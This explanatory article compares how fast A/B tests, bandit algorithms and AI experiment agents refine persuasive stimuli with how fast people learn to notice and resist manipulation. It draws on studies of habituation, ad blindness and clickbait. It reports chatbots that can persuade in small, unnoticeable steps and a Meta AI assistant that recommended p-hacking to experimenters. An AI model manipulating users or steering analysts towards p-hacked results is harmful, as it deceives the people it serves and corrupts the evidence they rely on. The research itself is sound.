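# Mismatch Between Machine Iteration Speed and Human Capacity to Notice Manipulation

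## What is compared when machine search is set against human noticing

Companies, political campaigns and AI systems can all influence people by trial and measurement. They show someone a headline, a button, an offer or a chat reply, record the response, keep what worked and change the rest. The claimed mismatch between machine iteration speed and human capacity to notice manipulation is that this cycle can run faster than people learn to recognise or resist what it produces. If this is right, each version has already been replaced by the time people learn to deal with it.

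Concern that sellers exploit people predates concern about how fast they do it. In 1999 the legal scholars Jon Hanson and Douglas Kysar argued that sellers will exploit people's predictable errors of judgement for profit, a practice they called market manipulation. Ryan Calo, another legal scholar, later argued that online markets make it worse. According to *Dark Patterns at Scale* (2019), a study of some 11,000 shopping websites, Calo's reasons are that an online shop can record and keep what each customer does, design the whole encounter, and contact the customer first. None of this requires speed, since a shop can exploit people for years with one good trick it never changes. The speed claim is narrower, because it compares how fast machines find new tricks with how fast people learn to notice them. It fails if people learn fast enough, or if what they learn about one trick also protects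 them against the next.

### Manipulation, noticing and resisting

An iteration is one round of trying a stimulus on a person, measuring the response and changing the next stimulus accordingly. The stimulus is whatever the person sees or hears. An adaptive persuasion system chooses its next stimulus based on measured responses to earlier ones. It can be a chatbot or a marketing team with a spreadsheet.

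Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving people or bypassing their judgement. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, contrasts it with persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, use "persuasion" for both, but similarly distinguish rational persuasion, which relies on relevant facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence, from manipulation, which exploits cognitive biases or misrepresents information. They concede that the two are hard to separate in practice. A fitness coach may cite good evidence about exercise and shame the client's body in the same session. Automated search makes them even harder to separate. A click looks the same in the data whether a good reason or a false deadline produced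 it, so a system that selects for clicks will keep both kinds of message.

Many philosophers hold that manipulation must be covert, though Michael Klenk has offered counterexamples. If it had to be covert, noticing it would end it by definition, so there would be nothing to test by experiment. It is better to leave covertness out of the definition and treat whether noticing protects people as an open question.

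Noticing means recognising that an influence attempt is under way and what it is meant to achieve, while resisting means not going along with it. Either can happen without the other. A shopper may know that a countdown timer is fake and hurry anyway, and people can stop responding to banner advertisements without ever having thought about them.

Psychologists have a theory for each kind of adaptation, and the one that involves understanding is persuasion knowledge. In *The Persuasion Knowledge Model*, Friestad and Wright (1994) complained that research had ignored what the targets of persuasion know about persuaders' goals and tactics and how to cope with them. Isaac and Calder (2025), in *Thirty years of persuasion knowledge research*, describe this knowledge as consumers' familiarity with common marketing tactics and their assumptions about what marketers hope to gain. It mainly changes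 what a message means to the person receiving it. For example, a customer who sees a salesperson's compliment as a sales tactic no longer takes it as a compliment. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) interprets the model as saying that people who recognise a persuasion attempt may resist the message or may only reinterpret it. Recognition also takes spare attention. According to the online notes *Persuasion and attitude change*, Campbell and Kirmani (2000) linked inferring a persuasive motive to how readily such motives come to mind and how much mental capacity a person has free.

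Habituation is the weakening of a response through repeated exposure that is not explained by tired senses or muscles, and it requires no understanding. *Habituation revisited* (Rankin et al., 2009) revised the standard list of its characteristics. The response declines towards a minimum level. It recovers at least partly if the stimulus is withheld, then declines faster the next time the stimulus is repeated. More frequent exposure speeds the decline. Habituation to one stimulus also spreads to similar stimuli.

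Habituation weakens a warning about an advertisement as readily as it weakens the advertisement's pull. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) followed 102 students who spent three weeks downloading phone apps from a store built for the study. The researchers told them never to install an app that asked for any of four risky permissions, such as deleting photos or selling browsing data, and made them pass a quiz on the list first. The share of risky apps that students rejected fell from 87% to 64% over the three weeks, yet in a survey at the end they still rated their concern about those permissions at 6 out of 7 on average. They still knew what the warnings meant but acted on them less often, which is a good reason to measure noticing and resisting separately.

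### Three speeds of search

"Machine speed" covers at least three different processes, and the mismatch looks different in each.

The familiar kind of search runs across many users. A company runs an A/B test, an experiment that randomly assigns users to two or more versions of a product and compares their behaviour. Each iteration lasts until enough users have gone through the test, so the pace depends on traffic. Real people see every version, including the failures, so they have at least some chance to learn while the search goes on.

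In search on simulated people, a system tests tactics on a software model of human behaviour and interacts with real users only after the search ends. Computing power determines how fast the search runs, and users can't notice anything during it because they haven't yet been exposed to the tactics. A tactic that exploits errors in the simulation may not work on real people.

A chatbot searches within one conversation when it treats each reply from the user as a measurement and adjusts its next message. El-Sayed and colleagues give this as one of their reasons for thinking that generative AI carries a new kind of risk. They add that long exchanges allow persuasion in small and sometimes unnoticeable steps, and that no human reviews most of the conversations. But the number of rounds gives the machine the least advantage in this kind of search, because the two sides take turns and the user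 gets one look at the system for every measurement it takes. Any mismatch within a single conversation must therefore come from how small the steps are, or from what the system had already learned from other people.

### The pooling asymmetry

For most of these systems, learning from other people is a bigger advantage than speed. In an invented example, a shop sells to 5.0% of visitors with one page design and to 5.5% with another. With 100,000 visitors to each design, the gap is about five times its standard error, so the shop can be confident that the second design sells more. A single visitor sees only one design and can't know whether she would have acted differently had she seen the other. By the usual statistical standards, she would need roughly 30,000 visits to each version to detect the same gap in her own behaviour.

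The pooling asymmetry is that the system learns from all users, while each person sees only a few variants and has no comparison group. It matters most for influences that can be detected only in averages. It matters much less when a person can detect the influence from a single example, such as a "last room available" notice that the customer can check elsewhere.

*When Big Data Enables Behavioral Manipulation* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2024) presents an economic model built around the asymmetry. A platform offers a user one product at a time, each of either high or low quality. A low-quality product normally produces bad news at a rate γ after the user buys it. But some low-quality products are "glossy", meaning that their attractive features hide all the bad news for a while. The gloss wears off at a rate ρ, so it lasts 1/ρ on average. The user knows that some products are glossy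 but cannot tell which, while the platform can tell because it has observed similar users.

Write μ for the probability that the user gives to the product being good, and λ for the probability that the product, if bad, is still glossy. As long as she keeps buying and no bad news arrives, μ rises at the rate

μ(1 − μ)(1 − λ)γ.

Each day without noticeable problems makes a user more confident in a product, but a bad product also has no noticeable problems while its initial appeal lasts. Her experience then misleads her, and the platform can pick products for which this will happen.

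Whether this harms her depends on ρ. If gloss wears off quickly, the platform earns more by steering users towards good products, and its extra knowledge leaves them better off. If gloss lasts, the platform gains at users' expense, and a larger catalogue makes things worse because it contains more glossy products. An earlier version, *A Model of Behavioral Manipulation* (2023), calls these the helpfulness effect and the manipulation effect. The Brookings Institution's summary of that version treats quick correction by users as equivalent to quickly fading gloss, because both leave little room for manipulation. This is close to a formal version of the mismatch claim, and it includes the condition under which the mismatch does no harm. The model is theoretical and doesn't estimate how long gloss lasts on any real product.

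Users can also pool what they learn, through reviews, journalists and friends. The 2023 paper notes that even perfectly rational users learn less from reviews than the platform does, because they see a summary of past scores while the platform sees the underlying behaviour. The seller may also control what users can learn from. *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried it?* (2026) models consumers who discover their own tastes by consuming. The provider chooses which goods to offer over time and can thereby set the speed of learning. More experience does not necessarily mean better learning. The paper's example is Microsoft, which limited people's exposure to Netscape's browser by installing its own as the default.

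### Replacement and transfer

A small calculation shows how the two rates interact. It is an illustration with invented numbers and comes from no study. Suppose a stimulus loses half its effect every h days, and the designer replaces it every T days with a fresh one of the same initial strength. After t days the remaining effect is exp(−kt), with k = ln 2/h. Averaged over the life of the stimulus, the share of the initial effect that the designer keeps is

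(1 − exp(−kT)) / (kT).

Suppose h is 30 days. A designer who replaces the stimulus every 14 days keeps about 85% of the effect, while one who replaces it every 180 days keeps about 24%. The share kept depends only on the ratio of the replacement interval T to h, so it falls by the same amount if people learn twice as fast or if T doubles.

The exponential curve has some support. *Learning in Plants*, a review of experiments on the sensitive plant *Mimosa pudica*, lists as a general feature of habituation that the response falls as a negative exponential of the number of presentations. However, real responses level off above zero and recover with rest, so a designer can reuse an old stimulus after a break instead of inventing a new one. The formula also gives only shares, so 85% can still be a very small amount. Simon argues that being persuasive is much easier than getting someone's attention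 and then changing a settled view.

The app-store experiment measured something similar to replacement. For about half of the students, the researchers changed the warning's colours, symbols or animations each time it appeared. Each further warning lowered the log-odds of rejecting a risky app by 0.027 when the design stayed fixed and by about 0.012 when it kept changing, so varying the design more than halved the rate of decline. The variation was used to protect people in this experiment, but nothing about the mechanism limits it to that use.

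So far every replacement has started at full strength, as though nothing people learned from one stimulus applied to the next. Transfer is the degree to which that learning does carry over. Suppose each replacement starts 10% weaker than the one before, because people have learned to recognize the type of tactic. The tenth replacement starts at 0.9¹⁰, or about 35% of full strength. The fortnightly designer reaches that point in 140 days, and the slow designer in almost five years.

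With this included, the fast designer still comes out ahead over the first six months, keeping on average 49% of the original effect against the slow designer's 24%. Over two years the order reverses, at roughly 17% against 20%, because the fast designer's gains come early and run out. This reversal depends on two assumptions. The first is that people learn something from each new design. If they instead learn a fixed amount per month, however many designs they see, the fast designer keeps the lead. The second is that search never finds a stronger stimulus. If each round improves the stimulus by 11%, that offsets transfer of 10% and the effect never wears down.

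How much transfer to expect depends on what people have learned. Habituation seems to transfer to things that resemble what people are used to. Vance, Eargle and colleagues (2019), in *The Fog of Warnings*, asked 600 people online to sort pictures of Batman into drawings and photographs. After each picture, participants had to dismiss a notice about their score. A single security warning appeared after either the first picture or the fifteenth. Among people who had already dismissed fourteen score notices, the odds of clicking through a warning that looked like the notices were 2.6 times as high. The rise was smaller and statistically weaker for a slightly less similar warning, and there was no detectable change for two warnings that looked quite different. Participants who got a picture of a yellow duck instead of a warning responded to it no faster late in the task than early, which counts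 against tiredness as the explanation. According to a 2025 paper with the same main title, the carry-over is unconscious and may occur even in people who can consciously tell warnings from notifications.

A designer can escape that sort of transfer by changing colours and layout. Persuasion knowledge should be harder to escape, because it concerns the tactic and the motive behind it, which can stay the same under a new design. The model of glossy products includes both extremes of transfer. At one extreme, the user learns nothing about other products from buying one, so a longer catalogue gives the platform more chances. At the other, which Acemoglu and colleagues consider in a footnote, the user draws inferences from the offers themselves. If she treats any offer other than the product she currently rates highest as a sign of manipulation, the platform cannot use its extra information. She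 does not have to find out which products are glossy or learn as fast as the platform does, but she also turns away offers that would have helped her.

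## How quickly experiments on large platforms find what works

A designer can improve a stimulus only as fast as she can find out which version works better. Large platforms find this out mostly through A/B tests, and the companies that run the most tests have published how many they run, how long each one takes and how often the tested change is an improvement.

### What happens in an A/B test

*Introduction and Motivation*, the opening chapter of Kohavi, Tang and Xu's (2020) handbook on online experiments, describes the usual procedure. The company first chooses a metric to improve, such as revenue or a weighted mix of revenue and signs of user satisfaction. Software assigns each user to the current version (the control) or the changed version (the treatment). It typically hashes the user's ID into an effectively random number, which is the same each time, so the user gets the same version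 on every visit. The site logs what everyone does, and analysts compare the metric between the two groups. Since only chance decided who saw which version, a difference too big to be luck must come from the change. If the treatment wins, the company can give it to everyone and use it as the control in the next test.

The number of users this takes depends on how small a difference the company wants to detect. For a yes-or-no outcome such as buying, the standard approximation is

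n = 16p(1 − p)/d²

where n is the number of users per version, p is the share who buy under the current version and d is the smallest change worth detecting. Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer (2022), in *A/B Testing Intuition Busters*, explain where the 16 comes from. A single user's outcome has variance p(1 − p), so the difference between two groups of n users has a standard error of √(2p(1 − p)/n). Analysts usually call a result significant if it lies at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For an 80% chance of clearing that bar, the true difference has to be another 0.84 standard errors beyond it, or 2.8 in total. Setting d to 2.8 standard errors and solving for n gives a factor of 2 × 2.8², about 15.7, which they round up to 16.

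Suppose 5% of visitors buy and the shop wants to detect a rise to 5.25%. Then d is 0.0025 and the shop needs about 121,600 users per version. Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues (2026), in *Power Analysis is Essential*, call an improvement of that size a large win. A platform with 10 million daily visitors could fill about 82 versions a day, even if each visitor took part in only one test.

One person who saw the page once a day would need about 333 years per version to detect the same difference in her own behaviour. People notice influence by recognising tactics rather than by comparing purchase rates, so this figure matters only for changes without a recognisable tactic, such as a slightly different layout. The effect she would miss is also very small, at one extra purchase per 400 visits.

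### Many tests side by side

*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) draws on published figures and a workshop with 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. It concludes that platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run from 10,000 to more than 100,000 tests a year. The public figures it cites include over 25,000 a year at Booking.com, about 100,000 at Microsoft and "hundreds of thousands" at Meta.

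Each round of testing takes longer than these totals suggest. The same experts say a typical test lasts anywhere from three days to three months, and an earlier survey of 13 organisations found that most tests last two weeks or less. Social media companies can sometimes finish within a week, but travel sites take longer because they have to wait for people to book. *Enterprise Experimentation with Hierarchical Entities* (2025) reports that tests typically last two to four weeks for LinkedIn's business products, where staff run over 1,000 tests a quarter. More traffic doesn't always shorten a test, because people behave differently on weekdays and at weekends, so a test that covers only Monday and Tuesday can mislead.

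A team that tests one version of a page at a time, for two weeks each, completes 26 tests a year. Companies reach 100,000 a year by running many tests at the same time.

They can do this because one user can take part in many tests at once. The software randomises each test separately, for example by hashing the user's ID together with the name of the test. Half of the people who see a new button then also see a new headline, and so do half of those who see the old button. The headline therefore affects both groups equally and doesn't distort the comparison between buttons. This fails only when two changes interact, as when one test turns the text blue and another turns the background blue. *Online Controlled Experiments at Large Scale* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2013) reported more than 200 tests running on any given day at Bing, Microsoft's search engine, with millions of users in each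 and automatic alerts for interactions. According to *The Surprising Power of Online Experiments* (Kohavi and Thomke, 2017), testing at Bing grew rapidly once the system allowed this overlap. A platform could therefore test far more than 82 versions a day.

Overlap between experiments probably also makes it harder for users to compare what they saw. The 2013 paper describes "millions of live variants of the site", so two friends discussing a website may well have used different versions of it.

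Most of these tests are not manipulative. *Democratizing online controlled experiments at Booking.com* (Lopez Kaufman, Pitchforth and Vermeer, 2017) reports that staff test every change, including bug fixes and infrastructure work, partly as a safety net. The company can trace damage to bookings to a particular test in less than a minute. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes tests of 5 to 14 days on software that suggests edits to programmers. Microsoft once tested a way to stop malware from inserting extra advertisements into Bing's pages, and users found what they wanted faster. The yearly totals measure how much companies can search, and only an unknown part of that searching is for ways to influence people against their interests.

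### Shifting traffic while the test runs

An ordinary A/B test keeps sending half its users to the worse version until the test ends. A bandit algorithm instead moves traffic towards the better version as results come in. The name comes from a gambler choosing among slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", without knowing which pays best.

*Generate to Explore, Select to Exploit* (2026) describes a bandit that chooses among headlines written by a language model. For each headline, the system keeps a probability distribution over its true click rate,

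Beta(1 + clicks, 1 + views − clicks).

Each headline's distribution is flat at first and narrows as views accumulate. Whenever a user arrives, the standard method, Thompson sampling, draws one random value from each distribution and shows the headline with the highest value.

Suppose headline A has had 5 clicks from 100 views and headline B has had 10 from 100. A's draw will beat B's about one time in ten, so A still gets around a tenth of the traffic and can recover if its poor start was bad luck. If both reach 1,000 views at the same click rates, A will almost never win a draw, so it almost stops being shown without anyone ending the test.

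Bandits work best when the response comes within seconds, as clicks do, and are less useful for slower responses such as hotel bookings or cancelled subscriptions. They still need large samples. Telling a 5% response rate from a 5.25% one takes on the order of 100,000 views per version, although a bandit sends fewer views to versions that are clearly worse. In the headline system, once the bandit has collected enough data, a neural network takes over and predicts which headline each user is most likely to click.

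### An unforeseen winner at Bing

In 2012 a Microsoft employee suggested lengthening the headlines of Bing's advertisements by adding the first line of the text below them. Managers had hundreds of proposals and gave this one low priority. More than six months passed before an engineer saw how little code it needed and started a test. Within hours, an automatic alert warned that revenue was too high. Such alerts usually point to a bug, like billing advertisers twice, but this time the revenue was real. Kohavi and Thomke put the increase at 12%, worth more than $100 million a year in the United States alone, with no harm to the main measures of user experience. Microsoft repeated the test several times and the result held.

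In this case the test took only hours, while the people took six months. The alert came quickly because the number of users a test needs is inversely proportional to the square of the effect's size. For a yes-or-no outcome with a base rate of 5%, detecting a 12% relative improvement takes only about 21,000 users per version. The same rule applies to revenue, although revenue is noisier.

The test also found a stimulus whose strength nobody at Bing had predicted, and Bing could use it without understanding why it worked. The revenue figure doesn't show whether the longer headlines helped people choose or just drew clicks they would otherwise not have made. Users can hardly prepare for an effect that the designers themselves didn't expect. But this case is extreme. According to Kohavi, Tang and Xu, Bing runs over 10,000 tests a year, and a simple change with so large an effect turns up only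 once every few years.

The metric determines which version wins a test. Kohavi and Thomke point out that worse search results would make people type more queries and click on more advertisements, so a test that counted either as success would favour worse results. Bing's managers chose to reward fewer queries per task and more tasks per user. That choice protects users only as far as these metrics reflect their interests. A two-week test also can't show how users will respond after months of learning.

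### Most ideas fail and most gains are small

Roughly 80 to 90% of the ideas that companies test on mature products don't improve the metric they were meant to improve. Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer collected success rates from several companies and calculated what share of apparent winners are false, meaning that the change did nothing and the result was luck.

| Company or product | Ideas that succeed | Apparent winners that are false |
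|---|---|---|
| Microsoft as a whole | 33% | 5.9% |
| Bing | 15% | 15.0% |
| Booking.com, Google Ads, Netflix | 10% | 22.0% |
| Airbnb search | 8% | 26.4% |

The last column follows from the others. Suppose a company tests 1,000 ideas and 10% of them work. If its tests have an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement, they find 80 of the 100 good ideas. The other 900 ideas do nothing, but at the usual threshold 2.5% of them look like improvements by chance, which adds 22 or 23 false winners. The company then launches about 102 changes, around 22% of which do nothing. Smaller samples raise this share because they make real improvements harder to detect. If the chance of detecting one falls to 20%, more than half of the winners are false.

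Real improvements are usually small. Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues, some of whom have reviewed thousands of tests, say changes typically move a metric by less than 1% and rarely by more than 2 or 3%. At Airbnb, 250 tests of search results over a year and a half raised bookings by 6% in total. The average successful test contributed 0.3%. Detecting a relative improvement of 0.3% on a base rate of 5% takes about 34 million users per version, which very few companies have.

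The same paper shows how badly small samples can mislead. An earlier study of 919 visits had reported that rounding the corners of buttons raised clicks by 55%. Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues repeated the comparison on three websites with between 1.9 and 2.8 million users each. One test lasted six weeks and the other two lasted sixteen. The estimated increases were 0.16%, 0.29% and 0.73%, and none was statistically distinguishable from zero.

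A single A/B test on a mature product rarely comes close to the 11% improvement per round that search would need to keep up with learning when transfer is 10%. Many tests together can do more. Kohavi and Thomke report that dozens of changes a month raised Bing's revenue per search by 10 to 25% a year, though that gain is for the whole product, not for one round of testing. A company that started with a weak design, or had a new kind of stimulus to explore, might improve much faster.

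### AI that writes the variants and runs the tests

Until recently, people had to think of and build every variant, and a good idea could wait for months, as Bing's did. Companies are now handing parts of this work to language models.

Some systems automate the writing. In the one that *Offline-to-Online Creative Optimization with Generative Models and Adaptive Testing* (2026) describes, generative models draft marketing copy and a second model, trained on the results of past A/B tests, scores the drafts. The scoring uses the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each text a score s and puts the probability that text i beats text j at

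exp(sᵢ) / (exp(sᵢ) + exp(sⱼ)).

Only the selected drafts go into a new online experiment, and its results determine the final choice. Drafts that would probably have failed never reach users, so users see less of the trial and error than in an ordinary series of tests. With systems trained on simulated users, real users see even less of it.

*Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (2026) reports a test of an AI system's proposal that web forms get more sign-ups if they are centred and have a soft shadow. A large consumer brand tried this on half of its page traffic and got 15,100 sign-ups, against 3,400 from the old design, a rise of 344%. Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer have worked on tens of thousands of tests and have never seen a change raise conversions by close to 300%. They advise assuming that a surprising figure is wrong until someone repeats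 the test. With thousands of sign-ups in each group, chance can't explain the difference, but a recording error or an unusually bad original form could.

Other systems also decide what to test next. In *A/B Agent*, Jiang, Xia and colleagues (2026) let an AI agent tune shopping recommendations at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company. After each round, the agent read the results and set up the next version, while human experts only checked for risks to the system. Each round used 10% of live traffic and lasted one or two days. The agent finished in 8 days, while human experts working on the same problem had taken 14. The agent was faster because it needed five rounds instead of ten, although its rounds were slightly longer on average (1.6 days against 1.4). Its final version raised the value of sales by 4.8%, compared with 2.7% for the experts' version. However, the confidence intervals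 run from 2.4 to 7.3% and from −0.2 to 5.6%, so the agent's lead could be chance.

*AgentX* (AgentX Team, 2026) describes a larger trial at the same company that automated almost the whole cycle. Over three weeks, three AI workers produced 374 ideas, of which 106 passed review, 100 went live and 10 did well enough for a full launch. The 10% success rate among live tests is about what people achieve at mature products. Only 2.7% of the AI workers' ideas reached launch, compared with 5.1% of engineers' ideas. But each AI worker kept about 12 tests running at a time, compared with 1.5 for an engineer, and produced 3.7 times as much additional app use per week. The launches in Kuaishou's main feed raised the time people spent in the app by 0.561%.

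Ideas were so easy to produce that the main obstacle was finding room to test them on the live platform. Of the 268 ideas that failed review, 65% failed because the setting they would have changed was unavailable, often because another test was already using it. Adding AI workers to produce more ideas can't remove that limit, and each live test still has to wait for real people to respond.

Other platforms use similar systems. *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (2026) describes AI agents at YouTube that quickly test changes to the recommendation model on stored data, then try the best ones in slower live tests. On a YouTube-wide metric, their improvements beat 64% of the launches engineers had made by hand in the previous six months. In *MLE Agents* (2026), agents improved a search-ranking model enough to raise search volume by 0.23%, but people set the objectives, reviewed the final model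 and controlled the live experiment. Like the two Kuaishou systems, these agents change which items people see but not the wording.

Experience at Meta suggests that demand for full automation is weaker than these trials imply. In *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale*, Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues (2026) describe an AI assistant they built for the company's experimenters. They at first hoped it would invent treatments and make decisions, but almost half of the requests were to fetch results, and people still decide what to launch.

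The assistant also made it easier to mistake chance results for real effects. In some sessions it recommended p-hacking, which means searching through data until something looks significant, for instance by leaving out days with unfavourable results. Someone who checks 20 unrelated metrics for a change that does nothing has a 64% chance of finding at least one "significant" difference. Such a search used to take analysts hours, but the assistant answers each new question in seconds. Meta now audits completed sessions for p-hacking, because hurried experimenters could otherwise accumulate false positives faster than real improvements.

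## How long people take to learn from ads, clickbait, phishing and companion chatbots

A typical A/B test lasts about two weeks, but users may keep adjusting to the winning version long after it ends. That adjustment is hard to measure because people's behaviour can change between day 1 and day 60 for other reasons, such as an approaching holiday or another team's change to the page. Engineers at Google found a way to isolate the effect of learning, at least for search ads.

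### Ad blindness on Google's search pages

Ad blindness means that people become less inclined to click on ads after experience with earlier ones. Google's engineers call the opposite change ad sightedness. In *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) explain why an ordinary A/B test can't measure either. If Google shows one group more ads for three months, clicks in that group jump at once because there are more ads to click on. The learned change builds up slowly and is often much smaller than this jump, so even a slight seasonal shift in the jump can hide it. The engineers tried to correct for such shifts with statistical models and found it "basically impossible".

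Their first solution was to show both groups the same page for a period after the test. Any remaining difference in behaviour must then come from what they saw during the test. But the result arrives only after the test ends, which can take months.

Their second solution measures users' learning day by day. One group sees the extra ads throughout the experiment. Each day, the software also picks a new random sample of users and shows them the extra ads for that day only. Both groups then see the same version of the page, but the first has been seeing it for weeks. If the new group clicks on 5.0% of ads and the long-exposed group on 4.8% (invented figures), the weeks of exposure have lowered the click rate by 0.2 percentage points.

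The software tracks browser cookies rather than people, so sceptics have asked whether the results only reflect something odd about cookies that survive for months. Hohnhold and O'Brien's team replies that ad quality reliably predicts how behaviour changes, which an oddity of cookies would not explain.

The curves are steep at first and then level off. Khosravi, Paes Leme and colleagues (2023), in *Preferences Evolve And So Should Your Bandits*, give the formula as

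U(t) = α(1 − e^(−βt))

where U(t) is the change in click rate after t days, α is the change that people eventually reach and β sets how fast they get there. They complete half of the change in ln 2/β days. Google's engineers followed ten changes to the number and ranking of ads. The final change depended on the quality of the ads, but curves with a single shared β fitted all ten reasonably well. In these experiments, then, people learned different amounts from different ads but at about the same speed. The curves describe whole groups, so some individuals may have changed within a day and others not at all.

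### Adjustment that takes months

Google's studies usually exposed users to a change for about three months. Sigerson and colleagues note that on phones, the learned effects were still growing after many weeks. Industry experts they consulted said that when a social media platform changes how it ranks content, the effect on the number of daily users takes around a month to reach half its final size.

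If that effect follows Google's curve, people have made 28% of their eventual adjustment after two weeks, 75% after two months and 88% after three, so a two-week test misses most of it. The earlier example of a designer who replaces a stimulus every two weeks uses the same half-life. The experts' figure covers everything that brings people back or keeps them away, including habit, so it is only a rough guide to how fast people learn about manipulation.

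The music service Pandora found even slower adjustment when it varied how many ads listeners heard. The effects after a year could be more than double those at two months. If they grew from zero along a curve like Google's, the half-life must have been more than two months. Compared with the experiment, statistical analyses of observational data, including some with rich controls, often misjudged the long-term effect and sometimes got its direction wrong, so a company that runs no long experiments can easily miss how its users are adapting.

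People learned mostly about quality from the ads on Google's pages. *Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) reports that blindness and sightedness depend on how relevant the earlier ads were and how good the pages behind them were. This learning carries over to new ads, so a user who has clicked on disappointing ads becomes less likely to click on the next one, even if she has never seen it before. Writing new ads quickly doesn't restore her interest, because she is reacting to the ads on the page in general. The protection is crude, since she also skips ads that would have helped her, and she may never have noticed a particular trick.

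Users' slow learning still changed what Google did. In 2011 the company altered its ad auction to give more weight to how satisfied users were after clicking. It also cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years, and Hohnhold and colleagues report that this benefited both users and the business. A short test might have suggested that more ads bring in more money. Slow learning protected users here because Google waited long enough to measure it and then had a financial reason to act. The engineers found users' reactions to changes in the page's design much harder to model, so these results may not carry over to deceptive interfaces.

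### A misleading button that lost its pull within days

People can also learn much faster. *Novelty and Primacy* (Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) describes a test on Microsoft's news homepage, msn.com, that replaced a button for the webmail service Outlook.com with one that opened the Mail app. Clicks on the button rose by 28%, clicks on the button next to it by 27% and clicks on the whole page by 4.7%.

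The extra clicks on the button fell rapidly from day to day, though the result had looked great at first. The researchers believe that people kept clicking because they expected their webmail to open, and may have tried the neighbouring button to see whether it had changed too. They stopped once they understood. Microsoft ended the test early to avoid annoying more users.

The button misled people by accident, and every click exposed the mistake within seconds, which made learning about as easy as it could be. In the model of glossy products, the button's gloss wore off almost at once. Someone who clicks on a poor search ad learns less, because one bad ad is weak evidence about the next.

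Even here, the daily totals were hard to read. The effect on all clicks faded after the first day, became too small to distinguish from chance and then became significant again on the last day. Grouping people by how many days they had used the page brings in a different error, since those with the most days are the most loyal users. Sadeghi and colleagues instead take the change over time in the treatment group and subtract the change over time in the control group:

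(T_late − T_early) − (C_late − C_early).

Here T and C are the average results in the treatment and control groups. A holiday that affects both groups equally cancels out. The method needs no special daily samples, so a company can apply it to ordinary tests. However, its estimates are wrong if the season changes the effect of the treatment.

Platforms may soon be able to forecast users' learning. Simionato, Tonon and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Cohort Inference*, combine comparisons among users who joined a test on different days, fit a curve to them and extend it into the future. In simulated tests of one to two weeks, this method's uncertainty range was half as wide as that of Google's daily method. The simulations used real click records from 41,768 users, but the researchers added the learning artificially. If the method works as well on real learning, a designer could use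 a test of ordinary length to predict how users will respond months later.

### Clickbait wins early and loses later

Some large platforms have measured the long-term effects of showing people more low-quality content, or less of it. Sigerson and colleagues collect several cases in which the first result was the opposite of the long-term effect.

| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
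| Facebook weakened its quality filters for a random group of users | After one month, activity was higher by most measures, with impressions up about 0.4% | After two years, activity was lower |
| YouTube ranked "trashy" and tabloid-style videos lower | After three weeks, watch time was down 0.5% | After three months, watch time had recovered and risen above the comparison group's |
| Facebook sent only relevant notifications | Time spent fell at first | After a year, time spent was higher |

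In the first Facebook experiment, most of the difference came from switching off the filters against clickbait and "ad farms" (pages that exist mainly to carry advertising). The reversal came somewhere between one month and two years on Facebook, and between three weeks and three months on YouTube. A two-week test would have favoured the worse content in both cases, though the early gains were small.

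The result reversed in these experiments, but users did not have to recognise clickbait for that to happen. They could find the service less rewarding and open it less often. Something similar happened when Bing deliberately made its search results worse. People at first put more effort into refining their queries, then gradually lost confidence and came back less often. Their response reduced the platform's gains but did not give them a better way to tell good content from bad.

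Khosravi and colleagues build Google's learning curve into a model of this kind of platform. Each item has an immediate click rate r and an end state b between 0 and 1. The user's goodwill q, also between 0 and 1, moves towards b if the platform keeps showing that item. She clicks with probability r × q, and after each item her goodwill becomes

(1 − λ)q + λb

where λ is the speed at which she learns. All items draw on the same goodwill, so a bad one reduces clicks on whatever comes next.

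A made-up example shows why a short test favours clickbait. Suppose an honest headline keeps goodwill at 1 and has a steady click rate of 6%. A clickbait headline starts at 12%, but its click rate falls towards 3.6% as goodwill falls from 1 towards 0.3, with half of the remaining decline happening every 30 days. Each group of readers sees only one kind of headline. Over a two-week test, clickbait averages 10.8% and easily beats the honest headline. Its daily click rate drops below the honest headline's after about 54 days, and its total clicks fall behind after about 146 days.

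Faster learning does not fully protect users from clickbait. In the extreme case, with λ equal to 1, the user's goodwill depends only on the last item. Khosravi and colleagues prove that the platform's best schedule then either repeats one item or alternates between two. With the numbers above, alternating gives an average click rate of 6.9%, against 6% for honest headlines alone and 3.6% for clickbait alone. A user who reacts instantly therefore still gets clickbait half of the time, because a single honest headline restores the goodwill that the last piece of clickbait used up.

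A platform would have to plan ahead to find such a schedule. The paper also proves that standard bandit algorithms, which search for the single best item, can fall behind the best schedule by an amount that grows in proportion to time. The paper's own algorithms do better but mostly assume the platform knows roughly how fast its users learn. The platform could estimate this with Google's method.

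### Reversals are rare

Most A/B tests show nothing like the Facebook result. Most of the experts Sigerson and colleagues consulted did not consider reversals a common problem, and the group suspected that published work overstates them because they are more interesting. Microsoft's researchers reported in 2012 that they could not find one experiment in which a significant result had become significant in the opposite direction. Netflix reviewed 200 A/B tests and found that the launch decision at two weeks agreed with the decision at two months in 95% of them.

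If people were learning to resist the changes that tests select, we would expect more of the changes that do well early on to do badly later. Perhaps people mostly fail to adapt, or perhaps most tested changes give them nothing to resist. The second explanation must account for a good part of the result, because companies also test bug fixes and ordinary improvements. For example, YouTube put a wider variety of recommendations on its home page, and the gain in daily viewers kept growing over more than four months. The experts' list of cases where reversals are more common also fits this explanation. It includes changes to content quality and games that get more money from players but drive them away. In both cases, the early gain plausibly comes from making things worse for users.

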